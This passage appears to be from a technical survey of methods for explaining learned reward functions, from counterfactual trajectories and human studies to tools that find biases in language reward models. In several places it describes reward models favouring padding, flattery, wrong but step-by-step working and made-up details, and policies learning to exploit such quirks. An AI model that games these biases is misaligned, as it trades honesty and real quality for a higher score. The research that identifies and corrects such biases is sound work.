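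Even one run contains a huge number of possible pairs. To choose among them, the researchers adapted six criteria from earlier work on counterfactual explanations. In the table, $\bar r_o$ and $\bar r_c$ are the average rewards of the original and the counterfactual, and $\pi$ is the policy of an agent trained on the learned reward.

| Criterion | Measure | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | $\lvert \bar r_o - \bar r_c \rvert$ | High |
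| Proximity | Distance between the states and actions in the two stretches | Low |
| Diversity | Difference from earlier pairs in length, starting time and whether the counterfactual does better or worse | High |
| State importance | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ at the starting state $s$ | High |
| Realisticness | $\bar r_c - \bar r_o$ | High |
| Sparsity | Total length of the two stretches | Low |

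State importance is high where the policy strongly prefers some actions to others. Realisticness is based on the idea that an agent trained on the reward would tend to earn a lot of it. Realisticness can conflict with validity. If the original earns an average reward of 5 and the counterfactual earns 0, the pair has a validity of 5 but a realisticness of −5. A counterfactual that earns more than the original scores well on both, but such counterfactuals should be rare when the original comes from a well-trained agent.

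A pair's overall quality is a weighted sum of the six measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To choose the weights, the researchers tried 30 random sets and kept the one whose pairs taught the learner the most.

### Searching for good pairs

The main generator adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It treats every state of the original run as a possible starting point and builds a counterfactual from there, one action at a time. To choose an action, it repeats four steps ten times:

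1. It picks a partly explored sequence of actions, balancing how good the sequence has looked so far against how rarely the search has tried it.
2. It extends that sequence by one new action.
3. It completes the sequence with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
4. It computes the quality of the resulting pair and updates its estimates for the actions that led there.

The search then commits to the action with the highest estimate and continues from the next state. Stopping is one of the available actions. To save time, the search ignores actions that the trained policy would take less than 0.3% of the time. After trying every starting point, it returns the best pair it found.

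A simpler alternative, Deviate and Continue, also tries every starting state. It leaves the original route for three steps, then follows the trained policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. A third generator chooses the starting state and actions at random.

| Generator | Average quality | Seconds per pair | Average length in steps | Average starting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.44 | 14.86 | 2.76 | 20.96 |
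| Deviate and Continue | 1.32 | 5.46 | 4.96 | 20.45 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 7.41 | 42.58 |

Both guided generators tend to select early starting points. Wehner attributes this to the larger number of people still waiting for rescue, which makes the choice of action matter more.

Such short stretches have a drawback that the researchers do not discuss. Suppose the learned reward contains potential shaping and there is no discounting. For two stretches of $T$ steps that end in states $e_o$ and $e_c$, the shaping changes the difference in average reward by

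$$\frac{\Phi(e_o) - \Phi(e_c)}{T}$$

This term can be larger when the stretches are shorter. A pair of three-step stretches may therefore show mainly that the reward favours one place over another, even if that preference doesn't affect which policy is best.

### A neural network as the learner

The researchers then trained a four-layer neural network on 800 pairs from each generator. Its inputs were 46 hand-made features of the trajectories, such as the time spent at the extinguisher or the average distance to the nearest person. In the single task, the network predicted the average reward of each stretch separately. In the contrastive task, it predicted the difference between the two averages. The researchers included the contrastive task because people seem to learn from counterfactuals by comparing outcomes.

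On new pairs from the generator that had supplied its training data, the network's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the learned reward's outputs. This was true of all three generators, including the random one. The researchers then used a mixed test set of 600 pairs, 200 from each generator:

| Generator of the training pairs | Single task | Contrastive task |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.60 | 0.59 |
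| Deviate and Continue | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the predictions can explain after the best linear rescaling. By this measure, predictions from the network trained on tree-search pairs could explain at least 90% of the variance on familiar pairs but about 36% on the mixed set. With random pairs, the share in the contrastive task was about 2%. A third of the mixed set came from each network's own generator, so the results on unfamiliar pairs alone were probably worse.

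Wehner suggests several reasons why the correlations stop at 0.6. The learned reward is noisy and often gives different values to situations that look alike. The 46 features may omit relevant details, since many are averages or totals over a whole stretch. The network may also have needed more examples, or more varied ones. Noise and missing details are less likely to be the main causes, because they should also have hurt predictions on familiar pairs, where the correlations were high. Poor coverage fits the results better. Random pairs start twice as late in the run, on average, so a network trained on them sees relatively few situations in which most people still need rescuing.

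The network is in effect a surrogate for the learned reward, and like the line fitted to part of a parabola, it did badly outside the region its examples covered. Local examples can give a learner global knowledge only if they cover the relevant situations or the learner already knows how to generalise between situations. People may be better at generalising than the network, and they would need to be, because nobody is going to study 800 pairs.

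Replacing the neural network with a linear model changed the ranking of the generators. The linear model's correlations were between 0.65 and 0.9 on familiar pairs and between 0.38 and 0.6 on the mixed set, where Deviate and Continue now did best. The neural network did clearly better on familiar pairs, but its best results on the mixed set were hardly better than the linear model's. Much of what it learned through its extra flexibility may have been specific to one generator.

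Across the 30 sets of weights, giving more weight to validity was most strongly associated with better predictions by the neural network. Four of the other criteria had moderate associations, and sparsity had almost none or a slightly negative one. The researchers warn against applying this result to people, who can compare only a few features at a time and would probably benefit more from short examples.

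All these results come from one environment and one learned reward, and no formal study has tested whether people learn from the pairs. Informally, Wehner and a few others found the pairs helpful and noticed situations in which the learned reward assigned no value to using the extinguisher. Finding such an error is a different task from predicting rewards, and a learner who is good at one may be bad at the other.

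The method also needs an agent already trained on the learned reward, both to supply the original runs and to help choose the counterfactuals. Wehner points out that this is a problem where a badly trained agent could do harm and people would want to check the reward before training one. Relying on the agent also keeps the examples close to what it does.

### People who are told the reward

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have studied how well people understand rewards after seeing different kinds of explanation. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) sets out their plan to compare six kinds, using only linear rewards. Three describe the reward's features and weights, and three describe the resulting policy, for instance through examples of behaviour.

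The restriction to linear rewards matters a great deal, because a list of weights explains a linear reward completely. Someone who sees only examples of behaviour has to infer the weights, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and faces the same ambiguity, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that as the number of features grew, people's workload rose and their understanding fell. Stating the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of the information was associated with a higher workload. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups related features. For example, a robot's separate penalties for hitting chairs, tables and walls might become a single penalty for hitting obstacles. For complex rewards, abstraction was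 associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

People do well when someone can tell them the reward directly, but nobody can do this for a neural network. The result therefore supports learning rewards in a readable form more than explaining a network afterwards. It also doesn't show how well people would handle an interaction.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) extended the experiments by varying the number of tasks a person had to do at once and the number of robots in a team. The results again showed a trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstraction was a promising compromise, but the groups had to suit the task and the user.

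### Two ways to measure understanding

Sanneman's thesis also reports an experiment on how to measure whether a person and an agent share a reward. A statistical analysis of four measures found two separate components: agreement about the features and their weights, and agreement about the best behaviour. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) uses one measure of each kind.

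For the first, participants rank the features by importance. Let $W_H$ be the set of pairwise comparisons implied by a participant's ranking, such as "A matters more than B", and $W_G$ the set implied by the actual reward. The feature-ranking score is

$$FR = \frac{\lvert W_H \cap W_G \rvert}{\lvert W_H \cup W_G \rvert}$$

If the correct order is A, B, C and the participant answers A, C, B, the two orders share two of four distinct pairwise comparisons, for a score of 0.5.

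For the second, participants show what they think is the best way to do a task. The score compares the reward of their route, $R_H$, with those of the best and worst possible routes:

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_H}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

If the best route earns 10, the worst earns −10 and the participant's earns 6, the score is 0.8. A participant can misjudge several weights and still find the best route.

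### How much detail people need

The 2024 study varied how detailed an explanation was. In one experiment, participants had to cross a 5-by-5 grid, where each square had a reward between −1 and 1, and collect as much reward as possible. In one version, the rewards decreased smoothly with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. A second experiment did the same with the colours of samples that participants collected.

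The researchers measure each explanation's complexity and distortion. Complexity is how much information the region gives about the exact square. With $k$ regions of equal size, it is $\log_2 k$ bits, or 0 for one region and 3 for eight. Distortion is the mean squared error from predicting each square's reward from its region alone. Dividing distortion by the variance of the rewards gives $1 - R^2$, so a map with low distortion is a surrogate with high fidelity.

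A small made-up example shows why the two numbers can differ. Four squares have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, −0.5 and −0.9. Both of the groupings below use two equal regions and have a complexity of one bit:

| Grouping | Predicted rewards | Distortion | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.7) and (−0.5, −0.9) | 0.8 and −0.7 | 0.025 | 0.96 |
| (0.9, −0.5) and (0.7, −0.9) | 0.2 and −0.1 | 0.565 | 0.04 |

Sanneman and colleagues used the same idea to vary distortion separately from complexity. Some of their maps grouped squares with similar rewards. Others grouped squares by column or row, which is just as complex but fits the rewards less well.

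They analysed answers from 45 people in each experiment. Understanding should fall as distortion rises, and workload, measured with a standard questionnaire from NASA, should rise with complexity. The rank correlations were:

| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best route and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
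| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 |
| Colours, with jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 |

Of the four workload correlations, only the one for the random grid is statistically significant by itself. When the researchers combined the two grids and allowed for differences between people, workload rose by 33.5 points for each unit of complexity, from a baseline of 79.8. Workload would therefore be about 84% higher for a map with a complexity of 2 than for a map with a single region. In the same analysis, raising distortion from 0 to 0.2 lowered the predicted route score from 1.02 to 0.58.

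A correlation of −0.97 is very strong for human answers. Participants were probably reading the order of the regions directly off the map, and if so, the score depends as much on the map as on the people. The level of the scores is also hard to interpret. At zero distortion, the fitted line predicts a feature-ranking score of only 0.35. A perfect ranking would score 1, and two complete rankings that agree on just half of their comparisons would score 0.33. The route score is more convincing because it requires people to use what they have read. For that score, the relationship held on the grids but not for the colours. The researchers suggest that the colour maps were harder to visualise.

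Still, this is useful evidence that a surrogate's fidelity matters to people as well as in calculations. The rewards were again linear, even the random one. Each square had a fixed value, and a route's reward was the sum of the values along it. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can understand from a summary an interaction in which one square's value depends on which others the participant has visited.

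### Letting a tester correct the reward

People can also use explanations to correct a learned reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. Because the recordings never show a dog on its own, they fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object. A car that learned the reward for stopping for pedestrians with dogs might not stop for a stray dog.

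Their method starts with ranked trajectories and estimates how probable each possible reward is. It then shows a tester the most probable reward's value at each of a series of test states, along with an attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed. The tester accepts or rejects the attribution. After a rejection, the tester can supply the correct attribution or choose between the rejected one and one from another plausible reward. The method rules out rewards that conflict with the answers and repeats the process until one passes every test.

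The paper analyses how much the tester's answers can achieve when the reward is linear. The gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights, so one correct gradient from the tester determines the whole reward. This helps little in practice, because a tester who could supply those weights could have written the reward by hand.

Choosing between two attributions is easier. If the tester picks the one closer in angle to the correct weights, the answer places those weights on one side of a plane through the origin. For random attributions, each choice halves the volume of possible weights on average, so removing a share $p$ of the volume takes

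$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

choices. Ten choices remove 99.9%. That sounds like near certainty, but volume is a misleading measure when there are many features. If the remaining region kept its shape, ten choices would reduce the uncertainty about each weight to a quarter with five features, and only to 71% with twenty. Mahmud and colleagues also note that real attributions may not be random, and the analysis assumes that the tester never makes a mistake.

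Saliency maps omit the sign of the reward's derivative with respect to each feature, so even a perfect map of $d$ features leaves up to $2^d$ possible reward functions, or up to 32 for five features.

For neural network rewards, the method adds a second term to the usual loss on ranked trajectories. If $D_1$ is the distance from the network's attribution to the one the tester preferred, and $D_2$ the distance to the one the tester rejected, the extra loss is

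$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha(D_2 - D_1)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the distances count. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with closeness to an attribution in place of reward.

### Five small environments

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small environments where some features always occurred together in training but not in the test. In LavaLand, for example, the training data contained no lava at all. The paper reports no human testers, and the answers were apparently computed from the true reward. The table gives the average true return of agents in the test environments, using choices between pairs of attributions:

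| Environment | Form of reward | No explanations | Gradient | Saliency | LIME | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Linear | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Linear | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Linear | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | Nonlinear | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Nonlinear | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

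Rewards corrected with gradients or LIME did about as well as the true reward in all three linear environments. More ranked trajectories could not have achieved this. Without explanations, accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for nonlinear ones, because additional trajectories from the same source contained the same coincidences.

Saliency maps were enough in WaterWorld, where the learner only had to learn whether the penalty came from the water or from its location. In DogWalk, the agent did far worse with saliency maps than without any explanations. The maps correctly showed that dogs mattered, but not whether encountering one was good or bad. A tester who approves such a map can therefore make a harmful reward look well supported.

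Results were more mixed for nonlinear rewards. In AVNav, a route-planning task, the gradient method closed about 68% of the gap between the uncorrected reward and the true one, and LIME closed 43%. In CoinRush, where an agent collects coins and avoids enemies, the gradient method on average came very close to the best return, but its worst result was 17.7.

The linear cases are easy because a linear reward has the same gradient everywhere, so a gradient taken in a state without lava correctly shows the effect of adding lava. For a nonlinear reward, that effect could be quite different from the derivative in a state without lava, and approval in one state may give no information about another.

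The dog example also depends on the choice of features. DogWalk has a separate feature for a person with a dog, so a reward that responds only to this combination gives little weight to dogs alone, and the tester can see the mistake. Suppose instead that the only features were "person" and "dog", and the tester looked at a state with both. Removing the dog would change the output of the faulty reward, which requires both, but not the output of the correct reward, which requires only one, because the person is still there. An attribution based on removing one feature at a time would give dogs a large score under the faulty reward and zero under the correct one, so a tester who wanted the car to stop for dogs would probably approve the wrong reward. To tell the two rewards apart, the tester would need a state with a dog and no person, but the test states come from the training data, which contain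 no such state.

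## Explaining single judgements of language reward models by rewriting responses

An explanation of DogWalk could refer to people and dogs because the designers had supplied those features. The input to a language reward model is a string of words with no fixed list of features, and the properties people care about, such as politeness or accuracy, usually belong to whole sentences. LIME deletes words at random, which mostly leaves broken text. Even when the result is fluent, the deletion can change the meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "Do not take both tablets together" turns sound advice into dangerous advice. Testing how politeness affects a score requires a ruder version of the same response that still reads naturally. Several recent explanation methods use language models to write such versions.

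### Which changes flip a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with a prompt and two responses, and call the higher-scoring response "chosen" and the other "rejected". They then have a separate language model rewrite both responses for each of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness, clarity and verbosity. The model picks out the words relevant to the attribute and uses them to rewrite the response. It makes the chosen response worse on that attribute and the rejected one better, which gives 30 rewritten responses per comparison.

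The reward model then scores each rewritten response against the other original response. The rewrite is a counterfactual if the preference flips and a semifactual if it stays the same.

In their example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The scores below are made up, but the pattern is theirs:

| Response | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: revise bonding types and practise with a friend | 2.0 | |
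| Rejected: a vague suggestion to read a book | 0.5 | |
| Chosen, made less helpful: revise "some things" | 1.2 | Semifactual |
| Chosen, made less harmless: copy from a friend | −0.4 | Counterfactual |

Making the chosen response's advice vaguer does not flip the preference, but making it advise cheating does. Whether a rewrite flips the preference depends on the chosen response's lead as well as on the attribute changed. If the rejected response had scored 1.5, the vaguer advice would have flipped the preference too, although it would still have lowered the chosen response's score by only 0.8 points.

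Jiang and colleagues build a global account from single comparisons by counting how often changing each attribute flips the preference. They call this the reward model's global sensitivity to the attribute. They tested the method on 150 comparisons from each of three preference datasets, using three open reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. One of their measures is coverage, the share of comparisons with at least one counterfactual. Coverage is a lenient standard. If each of the 15 rewrites of a response had an independent 10% chance of flipping the preference, 79% of comparisons would have at least one flip.

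Jiang and colleagues found that the ranking of attributes by sensitivity differed between datasets, and between rewrites of the chosen and the rejected response. "Global" here therefore means an average over one collection of comparisons. Jiang and colleagues also searched for the comparisons whose score changes best match the global pattern and presented these as typical examples. These examples make the average easier to understand, but because they are chosen to resemble it, they will tend to leave out exceptions.

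### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to make a response ruder may also correct its spelling or shorten it. The change in score then reflects all these edits, but the explanation attributes the whole change to rudeness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each response twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score, because both rewrites come from the same rewriter and should contain similar unintended edits.

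Let $w$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w')$ be a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w'$. The estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

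In both cases, $\delta$ is the score with the attribute minus the score without it. RATE estimates the attribute's average effect on the reward by averaging $\delta$ over all responses.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that ought to have almost no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, so that the attribute coincided with something the reward model penalises. One review gave these scores:

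| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as Reber and colleagues misspelled more words. So did the naive estimate, which compares the average scores of reviews with and without the attribute. The RATE estimate stayed near zero.

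They then replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a review is, and measured the effect of length, which should again be close to zero. They changed the mix of reviews in steps, from one with no relation between length and sentiment to one in which every positive review was long and every negative review was short. The naive estimate changed a lot with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, while the RATE estimate did not drift.

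An estimator that always returned zero would pass both of these tests. A third test, on how helpfulness affects scores from the reward model ArmoRM, is more informative because the effect should be positive. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of helpful responses that were also complex, the naive estimate grew, while RATE's remained positive and nearly constant. This shows that RATE can avoid bias from a misleading correlation and still detect a real effect. However, the true size of that effect is unknown, so the test cannot show that RATE measures it correctly.

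Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption can fail, as in one of their sentiment examples, where the rewriter turned a list of what a degree in criminal justice can do into a list of what it cannot do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the rewriter made the list positive again. The negative version is probably false, so the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites may include a penalty for falsehood. Rewriting twice would not remove such a penalty, because only the negative version contains the false claim.

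The other assumption is that the unintended changes do not interact with the attribute. Suppose politeness adds 2 points to a response with correct spelling and nothing to one with typos. If half of the original responses have typos and the rewriter always corrects them, RATE would report an average effect of 2 points, but the true average for the responses in the dataset is 1. For some purposes, 2 might be the more useful number, since a language model trained on the reward will rarely make typos.

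On several leading reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may mainly be an artefact of naive measurement. They also compared FsfairX-LLaMA3, which has a reputation for this bias, with a later model designed to reduce it. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the later model may have come to penalise complexity.

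Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist, which is a reason not to dismiss length bias. The two papers could both be right, since much of an apparent bias can come from the data while a smaller real one remains.

### Training a model to name the reasons

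Both of these methods require someone to choose the attributes in advance, so neither can reveal a preference that nobody thought to look for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) instead trains a language model to propose reasons for the reward model's preferences. The explainer receives a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the reward model scored higher. It then writes short descriptions of behaviours that may have led to the higher score, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

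The explainer first learns from 4,825 comparisons with descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several descriptions for each of up to 4,000 further comparisons, and another language model edits the responses to test each description. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. Finally, He and colleagues train the explainer to favour descriptions that passed both checks over those that did not.

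One of their examples uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" and the description quoted above:

| Check | Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Put a clear "no" at the start of the worse response | 0.30 | 3.03 |
| Remove | Move the answer to the end of the better response | 7.06 | 5.75 |

Both checks succeed, but they test slightly different things. The worse response had contained a muddled remark about cattle having wings, so the added sentence made its answer clear and correct as well as earlier, which probably explains some of the 2.7-point gain. The 1.3-point loss in the other check is better evidence about the effect of order, because that response kept its answer.

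Requiring a description to succeed in both directions gives some of the protection that RATE gets from its second rewrite, because an editor that always improved the text would help the description pass the first check but make the second harder to pass.

He and colleagues evaluated the explainers on 300 new comparisons, with three descriptions for each. They also measured preference prediction, in which a language model reads a description and the two responses, then picks the response that better fits the description. The prediction is correct if that response has the higher score. Each cell below gives the share of descriptions that passed both checks, followed by the accuracy of preference prediction:

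| Source of descriptions | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RM-Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21% / 74% | 23% / 72% | 19% / 74% |
| GPT-4o | 36% / 75% | 35% / 79% | 38% / 77% |
| Explainer before feedback | 32% / 74% | 27% / 61% | 36% / 75% |
| Explainer after feedback | 48% / 92% | 41% / 86% | 45% / 88% |

The last two rows show the explainer that passed both checks most often for each reward model. The reward model's feedback clearly helped. The improvement is unlikely to come from the explainer just learning to suit one editor, because the evaluation used a different one. Across three training runs of a smaller explainer for RM-Mistral, an average of 44% of descriptions passed both checks, about 6 points more than with GPT-4o.

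Even so, about half of the best explainer's descriptions failed at least one check. The standard is also low, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% of descriptions would pass both checks. (The rates may be lower partly because impossible edits count as failures.)

Preference prediction, where accuracy was 92%, tests whether a description states a recognisable difference in the right direction. The explainer already knew which response had scored higher when it wrote the description, so a description could pass by stating a difference that had no effect on the score. The test also doesn't show whether anyone could use the description to predict a new comparison.

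The result for contrastive explanations is not quite a fair test of Jiang and colleagues' method. GPT-4o selected three of the 15 attributes for each pair of responses, whereas the original method tries all 15 and reports which ones flip the preference. Broad attributes such as correctness are also hard to add with a small edit, and He and colleagues instruct the editor not to fix mistakes or add new facts. If a response scored higher because it was correct, a description saying so could easily fail the first check. Training would then steer the explainer towards attributes that are easier to add by editing, such as formatting.

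Some of the descriptions are still revealing. One prompt asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. Of two wrong responses, RM-Mistral gave a score of 4.8 to one that worked step by step to $v = 24$ and 2.4 to one that just stated $v = 4$. The explainer named the step-by-step working as a reason for the higher score. Adding such working to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing it from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. This case shows that RM-Mistral can reward the appearance of careful working when the working is wrong.

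### From local descriptions to a global list

He and colleagues also combined local descriptions into a global account of RM-Mistral. They generated descriptions for 100 new comparisons and used a numerical measure of text similarity to group descriptions with similar meanings. One language model summarised each group. Another merged the summaries and removed those that seemed specific to a task or subject, which left 15 general preferences.

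They do not report testing whether this list predicts the reward model's preferences, or mention removing descriptions that failed the checks. More than half of the descriptions for RM-Mistral failed at least one check in the main evaluation, so some items on the list may rest on weak evidence.

The list would also be hard to use for predicting, for example, whether the model would prefer a short, direct answer to a broad one. According to the list, the model favours answers that stick to the request, but also answers that go beyond it with background and wider implications. Both may be true for different prompts, but the list does not give the conditions under which each holds, and the step that removed task-specific patterns may have discarded that information.

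A simple test of the list would be to count how often a person or a language model can use it to predict the winner in new pairs of responses. Wehner and colleagues used a similar test for counterfactual trajectories.

### Using explanations to correct a reward model

To correct reward models, He and colleagues built separate lists of likely biases. They started with 50 comparisons for each reward model and kept a description only if it passed both checks and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference. The list for RM-Mistral had six biases, including padding, prestigious-sounding language, and precise statements of uncertainty that add credibility but no substance.

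They then took human comparisons from an existing dataset and wrote a bias into the rejected response, while trying to leave its quality unchanged. After filtering, they had between 528 and 811 such pairs for each model. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary comparisons and trained the reward model further. A control model received the same total amount of ordinary data. The scores below are for the original model, the control and the corrected model, in that order:

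| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 62.6 → 65.1 → 70.4 | 58.6 → 59.4 → 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 → 76.2 → 78.7 | 69.0 → 70.1 → 74.5 | 63.5 → 61.6 → 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 | 76.9 → 77.6 → 78.0 | 75.8 → 76.4 → 76.6 | 70.7 → 71.5 → 70.3 |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability. The correction worked for FsfairX-LLaMA3 and RM-Mistral, with little or no loss of general ability. For Skywork-V2, the corrected model beat the control by less than half a point on both bias benchmarks, which could easily be chance.

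On RewardHackBench, the control, which used ordinary data alone, produced 60% of the total improvement for FsfairX-LLaMA3 and 71% for RM-Mistral. The biases that He and colleagues found contributed much more on JudgeBiasBench. These results are evidence that the short lists of biases are useful, but they do not test the 15 general preferences, which were not used in the correction.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, look for the cause of a bad response in the reward model's training data. They describe the response by the reward model's final internal vector, and each training comparison by the difference between the vectors of its preferred and rejected responses. They then add the nearest training comparisons one by one until a weighted mix of them reproduces the bad response's vector, or the closest vector that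 any mix can reach. Because the output layer is linear, an exact match means that the reward is the same weighted mix of the leads that the reward model gives the preferred responses:

$$r(\bar x,\bar y) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big), \qquad \omega_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

The left side of this equation is a raw score, which includes an arbitrary offset, while the offsets on the right side cancel. The method also finds comparisons that resemble the response, which may not be the ones that caused its high score. Liu and colleagues tested the method indirectly by reversing the reward model's training on the selected comparisons and then training the language model further. The new responses to the affected prompts beat the old ones 69% to 81% of the time. This improvement is useful, but it does not show that the method found the right comparisons,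 because the language model had also received extra training on those same prompts.

### What an average hides

Suppose that putting a response in list form adds 2 points on prompts that ask for instructions and costs half a point on all others. If 20% of the prompts ask for instructions, the average effect is

$$0.2 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0$$

A language model trained on this reward would learn to use lists for instructions and avoid them elsewhere, because its choice of format can depend on the prompt. A global summary would not show this interaction between format and prompt, because the effects of lists cancel out when averaged across prompts.

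*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measured seven formatting preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts asking for guides to everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists.

Flip rates and average effects hide different things. In the made-up cases below, the chosen response's lead varies evenly between 0 and 4 points, and a rewrite changes its score:

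| Effect of the rewrite | Average effect | Preferences flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers every score by 1 | −1 | 25% |
| Lowers a quarter of scores by 4, leaves the rest unchanged | −1 | 25% |
| Lowers half of scores by 3, raises the other half by 3 | 0 | 37.5% |

Neither the average nor the flip rate distinguishes a small effect on all responses from a large effect on a quarter of them. The flip rate does show that the attribute in the last row matters, which the average does not. But it would not show that the rewrite raises half of the scores, because raising the score of a response that is already ahead does not flip the preference.

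Reber and colleagues also distinguish an attribute's average effect on responses that already have it from its average effect on those that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. For example, a reward model might lower its score sharply when a good response loses helpfulness but raise it only slightly when a poor one gains some. RATE's overall estimate weights the two effects by how common each kind of response is in the dataset, so the estimate for the same reward model could change with the dataset.

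The surface features that predict which response is labelled better can also vary within a benchmark. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for such features without using a reward model. In the Focus part of RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark with six parts, length and formatting are the main signs of a rejected response. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate features significantly predicted the label. A naive estimate of length's effect on a reward model's scores could therefore change with the mix of parts, even if the true effect were the same in all of them.

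The obvious remedy is to report effects separately for each kind of prompt, but this takes much more data. Splitting 512 prompts evenly into 20 topics leaves about 26 in each, which makes the margin of error for a topic about 4.5 times as large as for the whole set. Testing each topic separately also gives 20 chances to find a difference by luck.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by searching one topic at a time and checking the results on new prompts with strict statistical thresholds. A language model proposes features that seem common in high-scoring responses, and other language models rewrite the same response both with and without each feature. Both versions are rewrites, as in RATE. The search keeps features that raise the reward but harm the response according to a strong language model, then tries variations on the best ones. Seven of the 20 topics searched produced a total of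 17 candidate features, and 10 of these features passed the final test.

The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words, which the search found on prompts about political opinions. It also appeared on most topics that call for conversational text. On prompts about events that never happened, the search found that the model rewarded quotations attributed to officials. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and tested made-up details of any kind. These raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, while the judge preferred responses with them only 16% of the time. The search had described a real effect too narrowly, an error that also affects global lists built from local descriptions.

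### Reward models with planted preferences

For real reward models, nobody has a complete list of biases against which to check such a search. Wang and colleagues therefore also planted preferences of their own, in the spirit of Objectworld. They took an ordinary reward model and added a fixed bonus $b$ to the score of any response with a chosen feature. A second copy of the same model took the place of the judge and subtracted $b$ for that feature. They also added random noise to both scores, to represent all the other features that might matter. There were three planted features, which a simple text-matching rule could detect:

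- an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly"
- section headers
- bulleted or numbered lists

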